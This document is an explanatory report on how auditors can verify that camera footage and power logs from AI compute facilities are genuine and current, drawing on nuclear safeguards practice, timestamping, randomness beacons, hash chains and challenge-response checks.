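# Verifying that recorded monitoring footage of AI compute facilities reflects current conditions

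## What an auditor sees, and how it can be false

Remote monitoring of an AI compute facility means judging what goes on inside a building full of AI chips from records made there, such as video, photographs and readings of electrical power. The auditor, an outside party that must judge whether the operator keeps to a rule, relies mostly on these records, while the operator, the company or state body that runs the facility, has people in the building every day. Such monitoring matters for US export controls on AI chips, which work only if somebody can find out whether the chips stay where the buyer said they would go. It also matters for the international agreements on AI development that some researchers propose, which would need a similar check on compliance.

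Suppose an auditor abroad receives a month of recordings from a dozen fixed cameras in one hall of AI servers, along with a minute-by-minute log of the hall's power draw. The auditor must decide whether the servers are still there and running as declared. The recordings can show boxes in racks but little about what the boxes compute, and the power log doesn't identify what drew the electricity.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that cameras in an AI compute facility should mainly ensure that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips to get round the rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes video for the narrower purpose of confirming that exported chips are still at the authorised site. In the scheme proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025),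 power meters help to estimate a facility's total computing, so that the auditor can check whether the declared work adds up to that figure. Many of the technologies in that scheme do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested.

Auditors need something to compare both kinds of record with. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors visiting in person can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a list of which chips should be there. Nuclear inspection works the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check those declarations using measurements, facility layouts and surveillance. An early version of that system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. AI monitoring has the same limit, because even a flawless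 record of one hall contains no information about a second, undeclared hall elsewhere.

### The path from the hall to the reviewer

Between the racks and the auditor's screen a record passes through seven stages, and different people can interfere at each.

| Stage | What happens | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Racks stand in view and servers draw current | Operator's staff, contractors, server suppliers |
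| Lens or probe | Light enters the camera; a meter picks up the current | Operator's staff, installers, cleaners |
| Sensor | Light or current becomes a stream of numbers | Designer, factory, assembler, maintenance firm |
| Signing | The device attaches a code that protects the data | Device maker, whoever issues or holds the key |
| Storage | A recorder keeps the files | Whoever runs the recorder, often the operator |
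| Transmission | Files or a live stream travel to the auditor | Operator's network staff, telecoms carriers |
| Review | People or software examine the material | Auditor's staff, their software suppliers |

The operator can always reach the scene and the front of the lens, because the operator works there. What else the operator can reach depends largely on who owns and installs the equipment.

The sensor may be compromised too, although it looks like the safest stage because it sits inside a closed device. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of malicious changes to sensor hardware, assumes an attacker at any one step of design, fabrication, packaging, circuit-board assembly or maintenance. Different firms in different countries may handle these steps. The attacker alters the analog part of the circuit, which carries the measurement before it is digitized, in a way that still passes the usual validation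 tests. Digital protections apply only after this point, so the value they protect is already false. The threat model covers sensors in general, and a power meter in a data centre has a similar supply chain.

Signing footage relies on a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even a single pixel. A digital signature is a code made from the data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the data and that the data have not changed since. The check can't distinguish the camera from anyone else who has the key, so an operator that can extract the key from the camera can sign any footage it likes.

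Nuclear inspectors therefore put the key in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that shows lasting evidence if somebody has opened it. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 paper by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues from the US nuclear laboratory Sandia, describes a camera that signs the image inside the enclosure, close to the image sensor, before the data go anywhere else. According to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, if someone compromises a security-critical component, the agency can no longer authenticate the information the equipment produces. The design would suit a camera in a server hall as well as one in a fuel store. But inspectors must check the enclosures for signs of tampering from time to time, so an auditor who never visits loses much of the benefit.

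A signed file can still be lost or withheld during storage or transmission, but nobody can alter it without breaking the signature. If the files are signed later, such as when the operator's server exports them, they can be altered at any point before then.

A dozen cameras running for thirty days produce 8,640 hours of video, which no auditor will watch in full. Software has to pick out the moments when something moves, and if its threshold for motion is badly chosen, the auditor can miss an event just as if it had been cut from the file.

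### Four claims, and what makes each one false

An auditor who concludes from the files that the servers are there relies on four separate claims: the record comes from the stated device and place, it dates from the stated time, nobody has altered it, and the scene in front of the camera or meter was genuine. Baldwin and colleagues define authentication by the expected source, the expected time and the absence of modification, which covers the first three claims. Most of their paper is about verifying the fourth.

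**Device and place.** The typical deception here is relay, in which the operator passes off a feed from another hall or site as coming from the hall under audit. Rows of identical racks make this easier than in most buildings. A signature identifies the camera but not its location. Power readings have an equivalent weakness. *NoiSense* (2017), a paper on sensors in industrial plants, describes an attacker who swaps two sensors' labels in the control software, so that the system mistakes one sensor's readings for the other's. The attacker doesn't need to touch either sensor. *NoiSense* did not study data centres, but one that identifies its meters by software labels would be vulnerable to the same attack, and an empty hall could then appear to have a busy hall's load.

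**Time.** Replay means presenting an old genuine recording as if it were current. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), a paper on camera-guided robots, describes an attacker who records a long stretch of normal operation and later substitutes it for the live images while the robot does something else. Because the recording is genuine, a search for signs of editing inside the picture finds nothing. Sensor readings can be replayed too. *NoiSense* identifies each sensor by the particular noise in its signal, but acknowledges that replay might get past this check because the old readings contain the old noise. It cites Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as an example of replay. Replay suits a server hall better than a robot because nothing in the picture moves for hours at a time. A clock on the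 wall would help very little, since its owner can set it to any time, as Baldwin and colleagues observe.

**Integrity** means that a record has not changed since capture. Hashes and signatures protect it well against editing, but less well against omission. Suppose every file in the month's delivery passes its signature check, but three hours of one night are missing. If the camera numbers its files and signs the numbers too, the auditor can at least see the gap. The operator may then attribute it to a power cut, possibly truthfully. To separate faults from interference, the IAEA has its equipment regularly report "state-of-health" data on whether a device is working and whether there are signs of tampering. Even so, the agency warns in its glossary that an anomaly in surveillance does not necessarily mean that nuclear material is missing, and that only checking the material itself finally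 settles the matter. For a server hall, this would mean recounting the servers.

**A genuine scene.** As Baldwin and colleagues stress, signing begins at the camera and so cannot detect "before the lens" tampering. Their example is a still photograph of the scene placed in front of the camera, which then signs a true image of the photograph. This is scene substitution. The equivalent for a power log would be connecting the meter to something other than the declared servers. One partial remedy is to keep another camera in each camera's field of view, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. Baldwin and colleagues suggest this for nuclear sites, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend it for data centres.

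Staging is harder to deal with, because the camera films the real room but the objects in it are fake. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, US Department of Justice prosecutors allege that three men staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, for inspection at sites where a company was supposedly storing real ones that had already gone to China. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the three has since pleaded guilty, another denies the charges and the third has not appeared in court. If the allegations are right, signed, fresh and unaltered video of those sites would have shown the auditor the replicas the conspirators had set up.

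In a running hall, the power log can help expose non-working replicas, since they draw no current and the operator would have to falsify the log as well as the footage. Avellar and Grunewald note more generally that manipulating several independent monitoring systems at once is harder and more likely to be detected. However, any equipment that draws the same power as the real hardware would produce the same reading.

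Synthetic video, which is generated by software rather than filmed, can falsify any of the four claims, depending on where it enters the path. If somebody inserts it after a sealed camera has signed the real images, the signature check fails. If somebody shows it on a screen in front of that camera, this amounts to scene substitution, and the signature check passes. If the auditor joins a video call on the operator's equipment and nothing is signed, there is no signature check to detect it. Avellar and Grunewald regard synthetic video generated in real time as a significant threat to remote inspection. Its advantage over replay is that it can respond to the auditor's requests.

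Nearly all of these defences assume a trustworthy device on the operator's premises. In *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, Rührmair (2014) asks whether one party could prove a physical statement to a distant party without that assumption. A sealed camera is still the more practical starting point for auditing a server hall today, although someone could put a false scene in front of its lens.

### Recorded and current

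Even if the month's files pass every test, they only show the past. If the last frame was recorded at six in the evening on the 30th and the auditor opens the files at nine in the morning on the 2nd, the newest evidence is 39 hours old. A crew can empty a rack in much less time than that. The auditor can say that the servers were there on the evening of the 30th, but must infer anything about the morning of the 2nd from what the operator would or could have done in between.

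A record of age *d* is evidence only against changes that take longer than *d*. Dismantling an entire hall may take weeks, so footage from yesterday is decent evidence that most of it still stands, but swapping a few servers or starting a different computing job takes minutes or seconds. Freshness means that a record was captured within a stated recent interval, and the right interval depends on how fast the thing under audit can change.

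A feed labelled "live" may still show old footage, because the label comes from the sender. The auditor needs the delay to be short and of known length, and a clock on the operator's side cannot establish that by itself. A challenge-response check can do so by having the auditor send an unpredictable request whose effect must appear in the record. Suppose the auditor issues a new code at 10:00:00 on their own clock and, at 10:00:20 on the same clock, receives a picture of a technician holding it up in front of a rack. The picture, whether real or fabricated, must have been made within those twenty seconds, because nobody knew the code earlier. Avellar and Grunewald propose this kind of request for video walkthroughs of data centres, along with instructions to go to a particular rack or open a particular server. Such a check is usually called a liveness check when its purpose is to show that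 a feed comes from the scene now.

The check does not prove that the scene is genuine. A technician can hold up a fresh code in front of a dummy server, and a fast enough video generator might add the code to footage of a hall that does not exist. A response is stronger evidence the harder it would be to fake in the time allowed.

A live view does not replace the recordings. The IAEA uses surveillance to preserve "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of an item through the periods when no inspector is present. Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency's fixed cameras, like those the United Nations installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq, provided continuous monitoring, not live interactive sessions. For the server hall, the auditor needs a liveness check at the end of the month and also signed recordings without gaps for the month itself, because a check passed on the 2nd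 cannot show where the servers were on the 12th of the previous month.

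## What timestamps, signatures and challenges can prove

The operator's own equipment writes the dates on recorded files. To date a file independently, an auditor must establish the earliest and latest times it could have been made. Establishing the latest time is largely a solved problem, but the earliest time is much harder to establish for video than for text.

### The latest and the earliest possible time

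The operator can establish the latest time at which footage could have been recorded by depositing a hash of the file with a third party as soon as the file exists. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) set out the principle, and *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) made it an internet standard, RFC 3161. The operator sends only the hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds a serial number and the time from its own clock and signs the result. If an auditor later recomputes the hash from the file and it matches the signed one, the file existed in exactly that form when the authority signed. The authority never sees the footage, which matters to an operator that treats the inside of its hall as a trade secret.

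If an operator deposits the hashes of its recordings on the day they are made, it can't substitute footage that it films or generates later. But it could prepare several versions of the same hour that day, deposit a hash for each, and later produce the most convenient one, because the standard forbids the authority to examine the hash or to name the requester in its certificate. The auditor can prevent this by accepting only one deposit per camera per hour and receiving a copy of each deposit when it is made.

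The timestamping authority could agree with a client to certify a false date, and Haber and Stornetta point out that a simple deposit does nothing to prevent this. One of their remedies is to include data from earlier requests in each certificate, so that faking a date requires faking a whole chain of certificates. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a collusion attack on their scheme and attributes such failures to incomplete instructions for creating and checking timestamps.

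Their other remedy needs no central authority. The file's hash selects *k* other users at random, who must all sign it with the current time. If a fraction *p* of users would lie, a cheat must try about 1/*p*^*k* files to find one whose hash selects only liars. With half the users willing to lie and *k* = 20, that takes about a million attempts. Haber and Stornetta add that the cheat must also find a plausible document with a suitable hash. This hardly protects video, because changing one pixel produces a new hash without visibly changing the picture. Raising *k* to 60 solves the problem by increasing the number of attempts to about a billion billion. Adams and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, which is to obtain timestamps from two different authorities in case somebody steals one authority's signing key.

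To prove the earliest time a file could have been made, somebody has to put a value into it that nobody could have known before that time. A public randomness beacon publishes such values at fixed times. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the one run by the US standards agency NIST, which publishes 512 random bits every minute with a time and a signature. A file containing the value for 10:00 cannot have existed in that form before 10:00. If its hash reached a time-stamping authority by 10:05, somebody put the file together within those five minutes. The drand project's quicknet beacon publishes a value every three seconds (drand, 2023), so it can narrow that period further.

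Clock errors of a few tens of milliseconds or less hardly matter to an auditor dating footage to the minute. NIST (2025) reported an error of this size when an atomic clock behind some of its internet time servers failed in December 2025 and jumped by about 10 milliseconds. Such an error would matter to anyone inferring a camera's distance from signal delay, since light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds.

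An operator and an auditor from rival countries may not both trust a beacon run by one government. Whoever runs a beacon could calculate its values in advance and leak them. Kelsey and colleagues limit this by having the beacon periodically mix in outside values, so that its values can't be calculated beyond the next outside value. Users can also combine several beacons. The result is unpredictable if at least one is run honestly, as long as each beacon commits to its value before the others' values are revealed. In *Best internet crypto clock*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Leichter (2014) proposed that bodies including the Russian and Chinese governments run beacons for this purpose. Using several beacons also guards against outages. NIST's beacon stopped for about a month during the US government shutdown that began in December 2018, and an audit relying on it alone would have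 had no fresh values. The specification for NIST's beacon was still a draft in January 2025, when NIST wrote on its publication page that work on it continued.

### A fresh signature on an old scene

Suppose the operator takes footage from June, attaches the beacon value for 10:00 on 2 October, signs the combination and deposits its hash at 10:01. The signature is valid, the beacon value is correct and the deposit is prompt, even though the footage is from June.

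As Leichter argues, anyone who already has an old string of bits can wait for the beacon value to be published and then calculate any combination of the two, so no combination can prove that the string was unknown before then. The beacon value sets an earliest time only for things that depended on it, which in this case included the signature but not the pictures.

Sources differ on how hard it is to prove that something happened after a given moment. Starling Lab, a project at Stanford University, calls it simple because one need only include current information that nobody could have guessed, as when a hostage is photographed with that day's newspaper. Leichter uses the same photograph as an example of a proof that image editing has made worthless. The two views are compatible because a headline shows when the whole record was finished, not when each part of it was made. A written statement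 that quotes today's headline must have been finished today. So must a photograph or surveillance footage that contains the headline, but the rest of the image, including the hostage, may be older.

Signing at the moment of capture partly solves this. Haber and Stornetta note that a stamp added after a document is made is evidence only against back-dating, whereas stamping as part of making the document limits the time in both directions. Their example is a telephone switch that needs data from the previous call before it can process the next. A camera could similarly read a beacon value before each exposure and sign the value and the frame together. The auditor would then depend on the camera being unable to accept pictures from elsewhere. Leichter's simplest case is a tamper-proof box that signs S(T), which proves that somebody had the box after T but proves nothing about its surroundings.

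The value can prove that the scene itself is recent only if it changes something in front of the lens. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that the auditor will usually need either an object in view that lights up, moves or otherwise reacts to remote commands, or a light that shines into the scene from outside.

### Deleted, reordered and missing segments

Dating each file separately doesn't show that the series is complete. For that, the camera can link its files in a hash chain. If it cuts the recording into one-minute segments, 30 days give 43,200 of them, and the camera calculates for segment *n*

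h(*n*) = H( h(*n* − 1), *n*, time, segment *n* )

where H is the hash function and h(*n* − 1) is the result for the previous minute. If someone deletes segment 700, the result for segment 701 no longer fits the one before it. Swapping two segments has the same effect. Repairing the break means recalculating every later result, so an auditor who holds the last one can detect a change anywhere in the month.

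An operator with access to the calculation can make that repair unless somebody outside already holds results from the original chain. Kelsey and colleagues' beacon links its values in the same way, and they note that even its operator cannot alter past values undetected as long as other people have seen and recorded them. For a camera, sending the latest result to the auditor every hour, or 720 times in 30 days, would be enough. The operator would then have at most an hour in which to rewrite anything, and couldn't remove the end of the month's record unnoticed.

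Checking a long chain one link at a time is slow, since a year of one-minute segments has more than half a million links. The NIST beacon therefore adds links to the first value of each hour, day, month and year. Kelsey and colleagues tested 100,000 random pairs of values a year apart and found that the shortest chain between them averaged 63 values and never exceeded 124. A camera that linked its segments the same way would let an auditor check one disputed minute without downloading the whole year.

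An intact chain does not show that the camera was recording the whole time. When the NIST beacon shut down for a month, the last value before the gap was number 220,394 and the first one after it was number 220,395, with an intact link between them. Only the timestamps show the gap. If somebody switches a camera off for a night, it may also resume with the next number, so checking the numbers reveals withheld files but not periods when nothing was recorded. To find those periods, the auditor has to compare the timestamps with an agreed recording schedule. That comparison would not detect that somebody had turned the camera to face a wall.

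### When a faked answer matches a true one

A challenge-response check can fail even if the challenge is unpredictable and the answer arrives on time. Suppose the auditor sends a random code, and the operator's recorder prints it in a corner of the picture, signs the picture and returns it. The operator has the code, the signing key and last month's pictures, so it can run the same software on those pictures and produce an answer of exactly the same form. An auditor who doesn't know from another source what the hall looks like today can't distinguish the two answers, however sophisticated the analysis. This is an example of the simulation argument, which holds that an answer is no evidence about the hall if the operator can calculate it without the real hall.

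The same reasoning applies to power logs. The auditor might ask the operator to switch on an extra load of 10 kilowatts at a random minute and look for a step in the readings. An operator that controls the log can fake the step by replaying last month's figures with 10 kilowatts added to each one from that minute on.

Holding the code up on paper is only slightly better. *Proof of posteriority*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how someone could film a blank sheet of paper in advance and edit in the code once it is known. If the editing takes no longer than the video's running time, the fake can arrive as soon as a genuine video would. The post proposes letting the code control something that takes longer to simulate than to film. Its suggestions include moving a transparent sheet around in front of the lens, filming through a tank of glitter-filled water in which rising bubbles spell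 out the code, and shaking a string of clear and mirrored beads.

These ideas are speculative. According to the post, none is airtight, because a mathematical shortcut might make the reflections easy to calculate or the camera might not capture them in enough detail, and any such method will probably become outdated as computers improve. In a server hall, the object would have to interact visibly with the racks, for instance by reflecting them. Otherwise the operator could film real beads in another room and paste them over old footage of the hall, without any difficult simulation.

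A sound check therefore needs at least one thing that the operator can neither control nor calculate in time. This could be the key in a sealed camera, which the operator can't use to sign old files, or a physical response too complicated to simulate before the answer is due. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) tried the second approach in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, using the way a closed room and its contents scatter radio waves.

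Evidence that reaches the auditor independently of the operator could also work. If the grid company sent the auditor its own meter readings from the site boundary, the extra load would have to appear in those readings as well as in the operator's log. A 10-kilowatt step would be too small to notice in a large site's consumption, so the test load would need to be much bigger, and the readings would not show which building had drawn it. A state-owned grid company would also be an unreliable source if the same state runs the data centre.

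### How many checks are enough

A random 20-bit code has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible values, so a guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Each wrong guess is a failed check, so the operator cannot keep guessing. Even if it could, at one check a day it would take almost 2,900 years on average to guess correctly.

Practical instructions are usually far easier to guess. In a hall with 512 racks of eight servers each, an instruction to open one particular server has 4,096 possible versions, or 12 bits. At 20 seconds each, an operator could film every answer beforehand in about 23 hours, whereas filming an answer to every 20-bit code would take 243 days. But a longer code doesn't protect against an operator that waits for the code and then generates a video of the answer, since that operator doesn't have to guess.

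The auditor must also decide how often to check. Suppose the operator falsifies 2% of the hours in a year (about 175 of 8,760) and the auditor makes 150 checks at random times, or roughly one every two and a half days. Each check has a 98% chance of falling in an hour that was not falsified. The chance that all 150 do is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified hour.

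More generally, if the operator falsifies a fraction *f* of the time and a check that falls in a false hour exposes it with probability *q*, then *n* checks catch the operator with probability

1 − (1 − *qf* )^*n*

If 2% of the footage is fake (*f* = 0.02) and checking a fake exposes it half the time (*q* = 0.5), 150 checks have a 78% chance of exposing at least one fake. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 3/(*qf*) checks, which is 300 here.

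Rare falsification is much harder to catch. If the operator needs only 17.5 false hours a year, 150 perfect checks have just a 26% chance of finding one, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500 checks, or four a day. If the operator falsifies a single twelve-hour night, 150 checks a year will miss it about four times out of five. Lasting changes are easier to catch, because an operator that has permanently removed its servers must falsify every hour from then on. The next check will fall in a false hour, and with 150 checks a year the average wait for it is less than two and a half days. Random checks are therefore good at finding missing chips but likely to miss a brief visit by unauthorized people.

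All these figures assume that the operator can't predict the checks. If the auditor always calls on Monday at ten, the operator can falsify footage from the rest of the week at no risk. Kelsey and colleagues make the same point about product testing, where a manufacturer that can predict which items will be sampled can fake the rest. The auditor's choices may also be suspect, and NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists preventing auditors from biasing a selection, or being accused of it, as one of the project's goals. The parties could agree in advance to hold a check whenever the beacon's first value of the hour falls in the lowest 1.7% of its range. That would give about 150 checks a year, and both sides would learn of each one at the same moment.

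### How long the operator may take to answer

Even an unpredictable check fails if the operator can put things right before the answer is due. Let *W* be the time that the auditor allows. An honest operator needs a time *t*(honest) to answer, including delays on the network and any walking in the hall. A dishonest one can either restore the true situation, which takes *t*(restore), or produce a convincing fake, which takes *t*(fake). The check works only if

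*t*(honest) ≤ *W* < the smaller of *t*(restore) and *t*(fake)

If an honest answer takes longer than either restoring or faking, no value of *W* will work, and the auditor has to change the check itself.

An auditor might give a technician on a video call three minutes to reach a rack and open a server. Bringing servers back from another site takes hours, so this check detects missing servers unless the operator can fake the video in time. The auditor learns little about which computing job the servers were running, because the operator can switch jobs in seconds. If the operator can generate synthetic video of the whole walk in real time, *t*(fake) is close to zero and the check can't detect missing servers either.

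The response window also changes the sampling calculation. The chance of detection depends on the share of hours in which the operator couldn't restore the hall within *W*, which may be much smaller than the share in which the footage was false. Suppose that in 140 of the 175 false hours, the operator could restore the hall in time by sending a few people out of the room and reconnecting the live camera. Checks could then catch the operator only in the other 35 hours, or 0.4% of the year. The chance that 150 checks catch the operator falls from 95% to 45%.

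Shortening the response window helps, but only machines can answer within seconds at any hour. In the experiment by Tobisch and colleagues, setting a challenge and measuring the room's response took about 0.4 seconds. They also limit the time between challenges, perhaps to about a minute, because the operator could otherwise alter the room between two of them. One challenge a minute adds up to more than half a million a year, but their auditor knows the right answers only for a limited secret list recorded during a visit. The auditor therefore mixes the challenges on this list with decoys that the operator can't tell apart from them.

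Frequent deposits also make a quick restoration less useful to the operator. If the camera's hash chain reaches the auditor every minute, the operator can't change the footage from just before a challenge once the challenge arrives. The auditor can request that footage and look for a jump from old pictures to live ones. The jump may not be visible in a hall where nothing moves for hours. A physical watermark can help there. It is an unpredictable signal added to the scene or process so that genuine measurements must contain it. If the signal runs continuously, the operator has to keep faking it and can't wait for a check before restoring the live camera.

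A strict window also produces false alarms. Adams and colleagues advise users who rely on a random number rather than a local clock to treat any late response from a time-stamping authority as suspect, but add that the acceptable delay depends on the connection. Suppose network faults or a jammed door make an honest operator late for 1% of checks, which is an average of 1.5 late answers a year if there are 150 checks. A dishonest operator that falsifies 2% of hours faces about three more checks that it can't answer, and may let them run late and blame the network. If the auditor raises the alarm only at the fifth late answer in a year, an honest operator will trigger it in about 2% of years, and the dishonest one in slightly less than half, instead of the 95% calculated above. Sending an inspector after every late answer would recover most of the lost chance of detection, as long as the inspector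 arrives before the operator has had time to restore the hall.

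## Sealed and signed cameras in nuclear safeguards

Signing pictures at capture helps an auditor only if the camera cannot sign anything except what its own sensor records. The IAEA has the longest experience running surveillance cameras in buildings that somebody else controls. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* reports that the agency had about 60 optical surveillance systems by early 1976. One early camera held 8,000 frames, enough for 55 days at a picture every ten minutes, and a battery-powered clock recorded the time on each frame. Film carried no digital signature, so the main protection against somebody swapping the roll was the housing around it.

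In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission. In 2021 it had 1,378 cameras but monitored only 148 facilities remotely. Remote transmission is still the exception, since inspectors worked at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, according to the IAEA. Where a camera does not transmit its pictures, inspectors review them on site, as *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes.

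### From the sensor to the inspector

The IAEA's current surveillance camera is part of its Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the agency didn't buy a commercial camera because repeated searches found none that could run unattended for long periods in harsh conditions without costly changes. The agency planned to replace its older cameras between 2012 and 2020. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the change to the new camera modules as almost complete, about five years after the planned date.

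Fournier describes a sealed core in each camera that protects the image sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys together. If the sensor and the signing chip were in separate boxes, anyone who reached the cable between them could send the chip old pictures to sign. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) adds that the housing destroys the keys if somebody opens it.

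Inside the housing, the camera signs each picture and then encrypts it. Encryption prevents anyone without the right key from viewing the picture, which would matter to an operator worried about leaks from its server hall, but it adds nothing to the proof that the picture is genuine. The camera then sends the picture over a connection that is also encrypted and authenticated, using the same protocol as secure websites. Fournier counts three layers of cryptographic protection without naming them. They are probably the signature, the encryption of the picture and the secure connection.

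The inspectorate acts as the certificate authority and vouches for each camera's public key. If someone opens a camera and loses its keys, they can't just install new ones, because the inspectorate has not certified them. Pictures from before the break-in remain verifiable, since checking a signature takes only the public key. An auditor who seldom visits can notice remotely that signed pictures have stopped arriving, whereas scratches on a housing are visible only on site. A broken camera would also stop sending signed pictures, so someone would still have to check it in person.

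The NGSS also makes it harder to blame missing pictures on a power cut. The camera has its own battery and stores pictures on an internal memory card. A separate unit for each camera collects a second copy, and a set of mirrored drives holds a third. Each of these units has its own backup power. Cutting a cable interrupts transmission but doesn't destroy the record. A gap is more suspicious when innocent failures are rare, and the IAEA reports that its surveillance systems, electronic seals and other monitoring equipment had an availability above 99.9% between July 2024 and June 2025. The agency calculates this figure from the number of failures per use, so it does not measure how many hours of pictures were lost.

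NGSS cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. Stills save battery power and are easier to analyse than continuous video. The IAEA sets the interval so that the camera takes at least two pictures while somebody is moving an item, so the inspector can see which way it is going. If the quickest removal keeps the item in view for a time *T*, the interval must be no longer than *T*/2. Moving nuclear material in a storage facility may take a crane, and Fournier quotes the head of the agency's surveillance team as saying that less frequent pictures are enough there. A technician might carry a server out of view in one minute, so a camera there would need to take a picture every 30 seconds. Each camera would then take 86,400 pictures in 30 days, and the dozen cameras in the example hall would take just over a million.

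Software first decrypts the pictures, checks their signatures, reads the state-of-health data and marks pictures in which something has moved. Inspectors then judge whether the activity fits what the operator reported. Richter found that recording only when the scene changes can reduce the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20, which would leave about 52,000 of the million. The reduction would probably be smaller in a busy server hall, because the agency's cameras work best in storage areas where little happens.

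The IAEA is now adding machine learning to this review. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, describes AI as the basis for the agency's next generation of review software. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance pictures at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and it reports a substantial reduction in inspectors' review time. Software that recognises fuel containers would need retraining to recognise servers, and the auditor would have to test how often it missed one.

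Seals and signatures help an auditor only if the auditor receives the recordings. After Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed in December 2021 to replace cameras at a centrifuge workshop near Karaj, an Iranian official said that the IAEA would not see the recordings until sanctions were lifted, according to The Hindu's *Iran*.

### What a visit adds to the signature

A valid signature shows only that somebody used the camera's key, so the inspector also has to check the camera. Richter gives the example of a device that must work for three months without an inspector present, which leaves time for someone to tamper with it.

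The inspector first checks the enclosure for damage to the housing or to any tamper-indicating paint, then turns to the seals. Each of the agency's metal cap seals has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which staff record before issuing the seal. Inspectors replace the seals during a visit and take the old ones back to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the record. In 2016 the agency was checking about 16,000 of these seals a year. It is gradually replacing them with a newer type that inspectors can check on the spot.

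Electronic seals are probably more useful for a server hall, because technicians have legitimate reasons to open racks. They send pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre and record the time and duration of every opening. Operators may open and close the loop themselves, and inspectors later compare the seal's log with the operator's declared work. In the NGSS, a seal can also trigger a camera, so a loop through the doors of a row of racks could log each opening and photograph whoever opened the door. The agency has begun to replace its electronic seal with a new model, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. These seals protect nuclear material and monitoring equipment, and using them on racks that technicians open several times a day would be new.

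The inspector also looks for gaps in the recordings and compares the camera's clock with their own to see how far its timestamps can be trusted. If the clock was right at installation and is 90 seconds slow after 90 days, it has probably lost about a second a day, and the inspector can correct the timestamps in between. A clock that is an hour wrong needs an explanation, because somebody may have reset it.

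If all these checks succeed, a valid signature is good evidence that this camera's sensor recorded the picture at about the stated time and that nobody has changed it since. The auditor still has to trust whoever made the camera. The camera's location is less certain, because someone could take the whole camera off its bracket without breaking the seal on its housing. If it were moved within a fuel store, the change of view would probably be obvious, but in a hall of identical racks the next row may look the same. A second seal between the camera and its bracket would help, as would numbered signs that the auditor had fixed in place within the camera's view.

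Even a perfect camera record has a limited role in nuclear safeguards. Richter describes surveillance as registering anomalies while inspectors are away, rather than directly detecting the removal of material. Inspectors can calculate a probability of detection only at facilities where they regularly measure the material. In a data centre, cameras would likewise show only whether the last count of the servers was probably still correct.

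### Photographs in front of a sealed lens

Neither the signature nor the inspector's checks detect a photograph placed in front of the lens, because the protection begins at the sensor. The usual defence is to place cameras in one another's view, as Baldwin and colleagues suggested for nuclear sites. If two cameras face each other from opposite ends of an aisle, each can record someone putting a photograph in front of the other. To avoid being recorded, intruders would have to cover both cameras within the same interval between pictures. Two people could do this if the cameras took a picture every ten minutes, but not if they took one every second. Random intervals also help, and some of the agency's film cameras already offered them.

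A larger arrangement would be harder still to defeat. If each of the twelve cameras watched the next one in a ring, someone would have to cover all twelve within one interval to cover any of them unseen. But tall racks may block the lines of sight, and each camera needs enough resolution to show a sheet of paper at the far end of an aisle. Signatures strengthen the arrangement because the operator can't remove the intruder from camera B's pictures afterwards.

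Switching off the lights defeats every camera at once. The IAEA says surveillance eventually becomes inconclusive without light, and it developed a battery-powered LED lamp as a backup. Some server halls are dark whenever nobody is working in them, so an auditor would need such a lamp or infrared cameras. Otherwise someone could put up the photographs in the dark, and the footage would look normal once the lights came back on.

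The agency's 2011 equipment book also lists a laser range finder, then under development, to counter tampering in front of the lens. Such a device measures the distance to whatever the camera is facing. If the far wall is ten metres away and the reading is ten centimetres, something is blocking the view. Full-size dummy servers at the right distance would give the expected reading, so the range finder would not detect them.

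Where nuclear material is difficult to reach, the agency often covers a possible removal route with two devices that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a camera and a seal, or a camera and a laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a defined area. Two identical cameras don't qualify, because darkness or a software flaw would affect both. The agency had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024. Fournier describes another combination, in which inspectors use the pictures to find out what caused a change in radiation readings. In a server hall, the auditor could similarly match a drop in the power log at 02:10 with a picture of a technician at a particular rack. The auditor would have reason to investigate if a drop was unexplained, or if a technician removed a server and power didn't drop.

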